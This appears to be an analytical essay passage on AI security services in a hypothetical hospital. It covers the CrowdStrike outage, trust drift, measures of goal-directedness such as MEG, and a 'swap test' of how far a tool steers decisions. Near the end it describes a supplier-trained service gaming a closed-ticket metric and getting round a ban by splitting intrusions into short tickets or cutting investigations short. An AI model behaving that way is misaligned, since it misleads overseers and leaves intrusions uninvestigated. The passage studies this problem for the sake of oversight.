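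On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update, a small file of detection settings, to the sensor that watches for intrusions on its customers' Windows computers. The update required the sensor to check a 21st input value, but the sensor's code supplied only 20, so the sensor read memory it should not have. Because the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

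CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines, banks and hospitals relied on many of them. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Withdrawing the file did little for machines that could no longer start properly. In many cases staff had to go to each one, start it in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand.

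The outage shows that bounds on what a component may do don't cover what will stop working when it breaks. The sensor had a narrow job and did nothing outside it, but its failure had wide effects because of where it ran and how many organisations used it. The outage isn't evidence that decisions drift into tools, because no AI agent had chosen to take these machines offline and no AI approval step was involved.

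Customers could delay new versions of the sensor program, but the setting did not cover these smaller files. CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing such files in stages and let customers choose when to receive them. A hospital could hardly have removed the sensor in protest, since its computers would have had less protection against intruders until it installed a replacement.

The hospital's four services could leave it just as dependent. Suppose a supplier's update disables the investigation service for a day. If the analysts can still investigate from the logs, they will fall behind. If they can't, the hospital must either leave alerts unexamined or isolate machines without knowing why.

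### Telling earned trust from drift

Wider permissions may be a sign that the arrangement is working. A hospital lets nurses give certain drugs on their own once they have shown they can do it safely, and this isn't usually considered drift. If a service has proved reliable, keeping it under its original limits wastes analysts' time and may leave patients less safe.

Some of the evidence fits this reply. Within Anthropic, between August and December 2025, the coding agent's success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, though a model judged which tasks had succeeded. Other evidence from the Anthropic study is more ambiguous. Among all users, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before shortening somewhat. The growth was smooth and did not jump when new models came out.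 Anthropic suggests that regular users were gaining trust and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. But habit would also produce a smooth rise. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners said that what they permit an agent to do depends partly on how familiar they are with it, and people become familiar with unreliable tools too.

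A clean record also has to be longer than most people would guess. If a service makes a serious error in a share $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls below 5% only when

$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To be reasonably sure that fewer than one radiology isolation in 1,000 is a serious mistake, the hospital needs about 3,000 independently checked isolations with no such mistake. At 200 a quarter, this would take nearly four years. The supplier will probably replace the underlying model several times in that period, and results from one model may not apply to the next. The hospital could get an answer sooner by testing each new version on stored incidents with known outcomes, including some difficult ones, before letting it act.

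A few kinds of record would help the hospital distinguish trust that the services have earned from trust that has merely accumulated:

| What to record | Suggests earned trust | Suggests drift |
|---|---|---|
| What happened just before a permission widened | A test or audit with a good result | A backlog, a vacancy, or a supplier's new default |
| Who checked the cases that the services settled alone | Someone who judged a random sample without seeing the verdicts | Nobody |
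| What happened to the permission after a serious error | The hospital narrowed it until the cause was clear | It stayed the same |
| How analysts perform without the services | Measured regularly, and holding steady | Unknown, or getting worse |

Anthropic's settings data show little sign of earned trust by this standard, since they don't indicate that users tested the agent before allowing it to run any Python script. The companies' own changes to their defaults look somewhat better. Anthropic published tests of its check, some run by outsiders, and Microsoft cited better detection and a way to undo mistakes. However, neither company is a neutral judge, and Microsoft gave no count of wrongful removals.

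The hospital can also avoid some of the problem by making a wider permission less dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before and involved the user less. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent detected and undid it, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. The hospital could hold back changes to its detection rules in the same way, but not isolation, because a machine is either on the network or off it.

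Records of how analysts perform without the AI services are the most expensive to collect. Once or twice a year, the hospital could switch the services off for a weekday shift, bring in extra staff, and have its analysts handle the real queue from the logs while a separate team watched for anything urgent. The analysts would be slow, and the board might object to the cost. If the board objected because the analysts could no longer manage, the hospital would need to rebuild those skills before expanding the services' permissions any further.

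## Whether a tool that decides has acquired goals

Suppose the hospital's analysts approve 97% of what the proposing service recommends and could hardly run a shift without it. Staff may begin to say that "the system wants radiology offline". Whether that is literally true matters, because a system with goals of its own might find a way around a new restriction, whereas a badly configured one would follow its changed settings.

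### What deference changes

Sceptics reply that deferring to a tool spreads its errors but doesn't give it goals. If everyone in a building obeys a thermostat and its sensor breaks, the whole building overheats, but the thermostat still has no goals. They argue that deference is a change in the people. The proposing service runs the same code with the same permissions after an analyst stops reading its reports, so if it had no goals before, the analyst's tiredness can't have given it any. Influence doesn't require a mind either, since a general who decides by tossing a coin lets the coin direct an army. Sceptics can therefore accept that decisions have moved into the tools and still describe the result as a quality control problem.

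On the opposing view, what matters is which part of the whole steers outcomes. The priorities behind an isolation affect a patient whose scan is delayed, whether or not the software has desires. We also ask what an organisation's aims are so that we can predict what it will do and know whom to persuade. Ward managers who want fewer isolations need to persuade whoever sets the service's priorities, because persuading an analyst who approves whatever arrives won't change anything. On this view, the service, the analyst and the procedures together have an aim. Even the thermostat example can support this, because a thermostat and a boiler together hold a building at 20 degrees as the weather changes, which neither could do alone.

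Both sides could be right about the hospital, since one describes the tool and the other describes the arrangement around it. They still disagree about whether having a goal involves anything more than reliably steering towards a result.

### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ties goals to prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a strategy he calls the intentional stance. You treat the thing whose behaviour you want to predict as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. According to *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really does have beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards".

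This seems to let in too much. A lectern behaves as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes it because we already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it gains us nothing. He includes the thermostat, though he considers it about as degenerate a case as there could be. If you connected the same device to a water tank, it would regulate the water level, so its "beliefs" are hardly about heat. As a device gains more senses and more ways of acting, it fits fewer other settings, and its beliefs become more definite. Dennett sees "no magic moment" on the way from a thermostat to a person.

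The sceptic can answer with a condition from Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Saying that the animal wants food shows what these behaviours have in common, which a purely mechanical description would not. A simple thermostat fails this condition because one sensor and one switch account for everything it does.

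Some security tools can be predicted without attributing goals to them. If a service isolates any machine that matches a known signature, that rule is enough to predict what it will do. A service built on a language model may search the logs in a different order each time, switch to device records when a log is missing, and still produce an account of the intrusion. The best way to predict it could be to treat it as trying to find the intruder. The analyst who approves its decisions is plainly an intentional system, but if the analyst approves everything, we can predict the night's approvals just as well without considering the analyst's beliefs about intruders. We could then predict what the service and the analyst do together from the service's apparent priorities alone.

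Deference makes the pair easier to predict from the tool's priorities, but the best way to predict the tool's own recommendations stays the same. So on Dennett's account, the sceptic is right that obedience gives a tool no new desires. The thermostat may still be a poor comparison for a language model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents (AI agents built on such models) have beliefs and desires on every viable theory that defines these by how a system tends to behave or how well we can interpret it. It allows that they would have no desires if desire requires feeling and AI systems can't be conscious. Neither point depends on whether people obey the agents.

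It would also be hard to say which desires a language model has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we can guess its drives, such as feeding and fleeing. With a language model, we are unsure of both the beliefs and the drives. If the service recommends isolating RAD-14, that is consistent with believing an intruder is present and aiming to stop the theft, but also with being unsure and aiming to settle the case.

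### Goals as adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more demanding account. It defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

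Their basic example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The mouse goes right. If the experimenters change the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it starts going left. It would also start going left if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice made it slip three-quarters of the time. The test is whether a system changes its behaviour when the consequences of that behaviour change and it has a way of finding out that they have.

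A thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching on the heater in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually doesn't. They argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

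Suppose the hospital rearranges its network so that isolating a radiology workstation also disconnects the scanner. A fixed service with no information about this keeps recommending isolation, so it fails the test. If the supplier retrains it on the results and the next version recommends something else, the service and its supplier together pass. A service built on a language model might pass without retraining, if it changed its proposals once someone added the fact about the scanner to its instructions. An analyst who heard about the scanner would normally start refusing isolations, unless they were approving recommendations without reading them.

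The closest match to the pair in the paper is an arrangement called actor-critic. The critic's objective is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's is to follow the critic's advice by choosing the action it rates highest. If the world changes but the advice doesn't, the actor carries on as before. Yet when Kenton and colleagues treat the two as a single agent, that agent has an incentive to influence the world to gain reward, which is not the objective of either part.

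They also warn that a modeller who leaves the actor out, on the grounds that it only does as it is told, wrongly concludes that the system isn't trying to influence the world at all. The warning applies to the hospital, where a deferential analyst is easy to leave out for the same reason. This is a good reason to look at the whole arrangement, but a critic in training keeps learning from results, so the comparison with the hospital works only if the supplier or somebody else keeps adjusting the service in response to what happens.

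Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. In one of their cases, a human and a robot share the same objective, and the method wrongly assigns all of their decisions to one agent. It could make the same mistake with an analyst and a service that both aim to contain intruders.

### Goals as a measurable quantity

Both accounts so far leave open how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They propose a goal, expressed as a utility function $U$ that scores outcomes, and ask how much better it predicts a system's decisions than random guessing would. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

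$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*} \; E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^*(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The model behaviour $\pi^*$ pursues $U$ with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. Trying every level of competence means that a clumsy system can still count as having a goal.

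In the paper's example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse predicts its choices with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing by coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69.

For a yes-or-no decision with equal stakes on both sides, the formula reduces to

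$$\mathrm{MEG} = \ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of decisions that serve the goal. Suppose that half of the machines in question have an intruder, and that the service makes the right recommendation in 90% of cases. The analyst follows 97% of recommendations. The goal under test is to isolate the machines that have intruders and leave the others alone.

| What we score | Share of decisions that fit the goal | MEG |
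|---|---|---|
| The service's recommendations | 90% | 0.37 |
| The analyst's decisions, if the analyst sees only the recommendation | 97% | 0.56 |
| The pair's final actions, if the analyst overrides at random | 87.6% | 0.32 |
| The pair's final actions, if every override corrects an error | 93% | 0.44 |

In the second row, the analyst has no other information, so the fitting decision is to follow the recommendation, and agreeing earns the highest score. The goal of agreeing with the service would also score 0.56, so we can't tell from the score which goal the analyst is pursuing. If we assume instead that the analyst can read the logs, the score towards containment with random overrides falls to 0.32. In the last two rows, which are more informative, the analyst overrides 3% of recommendations. These overrides make the pair less goal-directed than the service alone in one row and more goal-directed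 in the other.

The measure also bears on the argument about deference, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero towards anything it can't affect. If analysts ignored the service completely, it would score zero towards containment, however good its recommendations were. On this account, the sceptic's claim that deference can't change anything about the tool is therefore too strong. But above zero, the amount of deference makes no difference. If the analyst followed the service in 5% of cases and decided the rest without regard to it, the service would still score 0.37. Raising that share to 97% would make the service far more powerful but no more goal-directed, because it would only widen the gap in value between the service's options, and multiplying a utility function by a constant does not change the score.

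A service that always isolated exactly the wrong machines would score as highly as one that was always right, because MacDermott and colleagues measure how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. A low score may only mean that the hospital tested the wrong goal. The hospital also couldn't calculate the score from its ticket records alone, because the method requires running other behaviours in the same environment, presumably in a simulation; the published experiments used a small grid with a cliff.

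Behaviour alone may not show whether a service has a goal. A service can fail at a task because it lacks the ability, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to measure what a model can do before assessing how fully it applies those abilities to the whole task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model as it navigated a grid. They found a rough internal map of the model's position and the goal's, and the model's moves broadly matched that map. This is better evidence of a goal than the moves alone, though a grid is much simpler than a hospital network.

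### A swap test

How much a tool steers decisions is easier to measure than whether it has goals. Suppose the proposing service makes 1,000 recommendations, and the analyst follows 970 and decides the other 30 independently of the service. The hospital then changes the service's priorities, for example by giving more weight to stopping data theft and less to keeping machines online, and replays the cases in a simulation. The change reverses 200 recommendations. If the analyst's independent decisions are spread evenly across the cases, six of them fall among those 200, so about 194 final actions change.

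Next, the hospital restores the service's original priorities and instead changes the analyst's, with a briefing that puts patient care first. Suppose 10 final actions change.

These two numbers aren't yet a fair comparison, because the briefing may have been a smaller change than the new settings. To correct for this, the hospital could have the analyst judge all 1,000 cases without seeing the recommendations, once before the briefing and once after it. If 200 of those unaided judgements also reverse, the two changes are the same size. In that case, 97% of the change in the service's priorities reached the network, compared with 5% of the change in the analyst's, so the service largely determines what happens on the network, at least over the range the hospital tested.

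If the new priorities had led the service to recommend isolating the infusion-pump server, the analyst would probably have refused, and far fewer than 97% of the reversals would have taken effect. An analyst who tolerates most proposals but stops outrageous ones still limits what the tool can do. The test could also miss slower ways that analysts influence a tool. At the university SOC with the AI companion, analysts rewrote its standing instructions, so a change in their priorities could later affect many cases through the tool.

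The result does not show that the service has goals of its own. If the hospital replaced the service with a printed sheet of 1,000 recommendations and reversed 200 entries, the same 194 actions would change. The test would give the same result for a language model, a sheet of paper or the general's coin.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) sets out three conditions for free will, which requires more than having a goal. The system must be an agent that acts on states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those states must make the difference to its actions. A sleepwalker who breaks a window makes a difference to the window without meeting these conditions. Similarly, the swap test shows that the service's settings make a difference, but not that they amount to desires. List argues that an AI system could meet all three conditions, and that we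 should judge a system by whether treating it as an agent helps explain what it does. We would have to study the service to find out, and the analyst's habits have no bearing on the answer.

The test is more useful for understanding responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish a person's assigned duties from their actual contribution to outcomes. An earlier model they discuss sets responsibility at $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of other things that would have had to be different for the person's choice to decide the outcome. The hospital's analyst could have stopped any isolation by refusing it, so $N$ is 0 and the analyst is fully responsible for each one.

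Douer and Meyer prefer to average a person's contribution over all the situations that might arise. They find that this average is often small, even when the person has major functions, so they consider policies of keeping a human in the loop misleading. Both approaches describe something true of the analyst, who could have prevented any particular isolation but had little effect on the overall pattern. A hospital that blames the analyst for the pattern considers only the analyst's power to refuse.

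### Whose priorities the tool carries

A tool with no ends of its own can still carry someone else's, and Drexler would look for the goals in people and institutions anyway. The hospital's proposing service could carry priorities from several places at once:

| Source | How the priority gets in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The designers | They decide what counts as an error in training | A missed intrusion costs ten times as much as a false alarm |
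| The vendor | It sets the defaults and decides when to update | Proposals favour responses that need the vendor's other products |
| The hospital | Its board writes a policy | The services may never isolate the infusion-pump server |
| A proxy | People judge the service by a number that stands in for what they want | Alerts closed per hour |

The hospital can run the swap test on these too. If loading a different hospital's policy reverses 15 recommendations in 1,000 and installing the vendor's next version reverses 120, the vendor has more say over ordinary cases than the board does. That may be acceptable, but the board should know about it.

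A proxy can be hard to detect because it usually leads to the same actions as the real goal. Isolating an infected laptop both stops the intruder and closes the ticket. As long as most cases are like this, "contain intruders" and "close tickets quickly" predict the same recommendations and get similar MEG scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the conditions might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit. In the hospital, this could mean staging an intrusion in which the right response is to leave a machine online for an hour and trace where the data is going. A service that has in effect learned to close tickets would isolate the machine at once.

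One of their theorems shows that if a system can reach its goal only through certain intermediate results, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards those results as towards the goal. The proposing service can affect the network only through the analyst's approvals. We should therefore expect its proposals to look carefully designed to win approval in each situation, whether it pursues containment or approval for its own sake.

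Replacing one proxy with another may not help either. Some researchers worried that content recommenders would push people towards extreme views to make their clicks easier to predict. They proposed optimising for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that this may fail if engineers build the model from past user data. A change in how people react to recommendations then changes the model and, through it, the recommendations, so the system still adapts to its influence on people. A supplier that scored proposals by predicted approval, using a model of past approvals, would face the same problem.

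### How a proxy steers without an agent

A proxy can shape the hospital's defence even if no part of the software is an agent. Suppose the filter passes 150 cases a day to analysts who have 60 hours between them. 120 of the cases take 20 minutes each and the other 30 take an hour each, for a total of 70 hours. Cases still open at the end of the day lapse. The hospital judges its tools by the number of cases closed, so an engineer sets the queue to show the shortest cases first.

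| Order of the queue | Short cases closed | Long cases closed | All cases closed | Long cases nobody investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 103 | 26 | 129 | 4 |
| Shortest first | 120 | 20 | 140 | 10 |

The number of closed cases rises by about 9%, and the manager is pleased. But the hospital now ignores more than twice as many of the long cases. If careful intruders leave traces that take an hour to untangle, the new ordering helps them. Nobody at the hospital wanted that, and every analyst may have conscientiously investigated every case on the screen.

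The queue is only a sorting rule. It fails the test of Kenton and colleagues because it would keep putting long cases last even if all the intruders were in them. Saying that it sorts by expected time predicts its behaviour just as well as saying that it "wants" to close tickets. The sceptic is right about this component, but the proxy still determines which intrusions the hospital investigates.

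The lack of an agent makes the problem easier to fix. If the hospital bans shortest-first sorting, the queue goes back to oldest-first and the long cases get their share of attention again. The problem would be harder to fix if the supplier chose the settings for each new version by comparing how many cases they closed. The supplier and the service together would then be adapting to results, which makes them an agent on this definition. After the ban, the next version might split one intrusion into three short tickets, or end difficult investigations after five minutes, because those settings scored well in the supplier's trials. This could happen without anyone at the supplier intending to evade the ban.

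The hospital can find out which situation it is in by blocking one way of raising the number and checking whether another appears in the next few versions. If new ways keep appearing, banning each one will not be enough, and the hospital should change the number it uses to judge the service.
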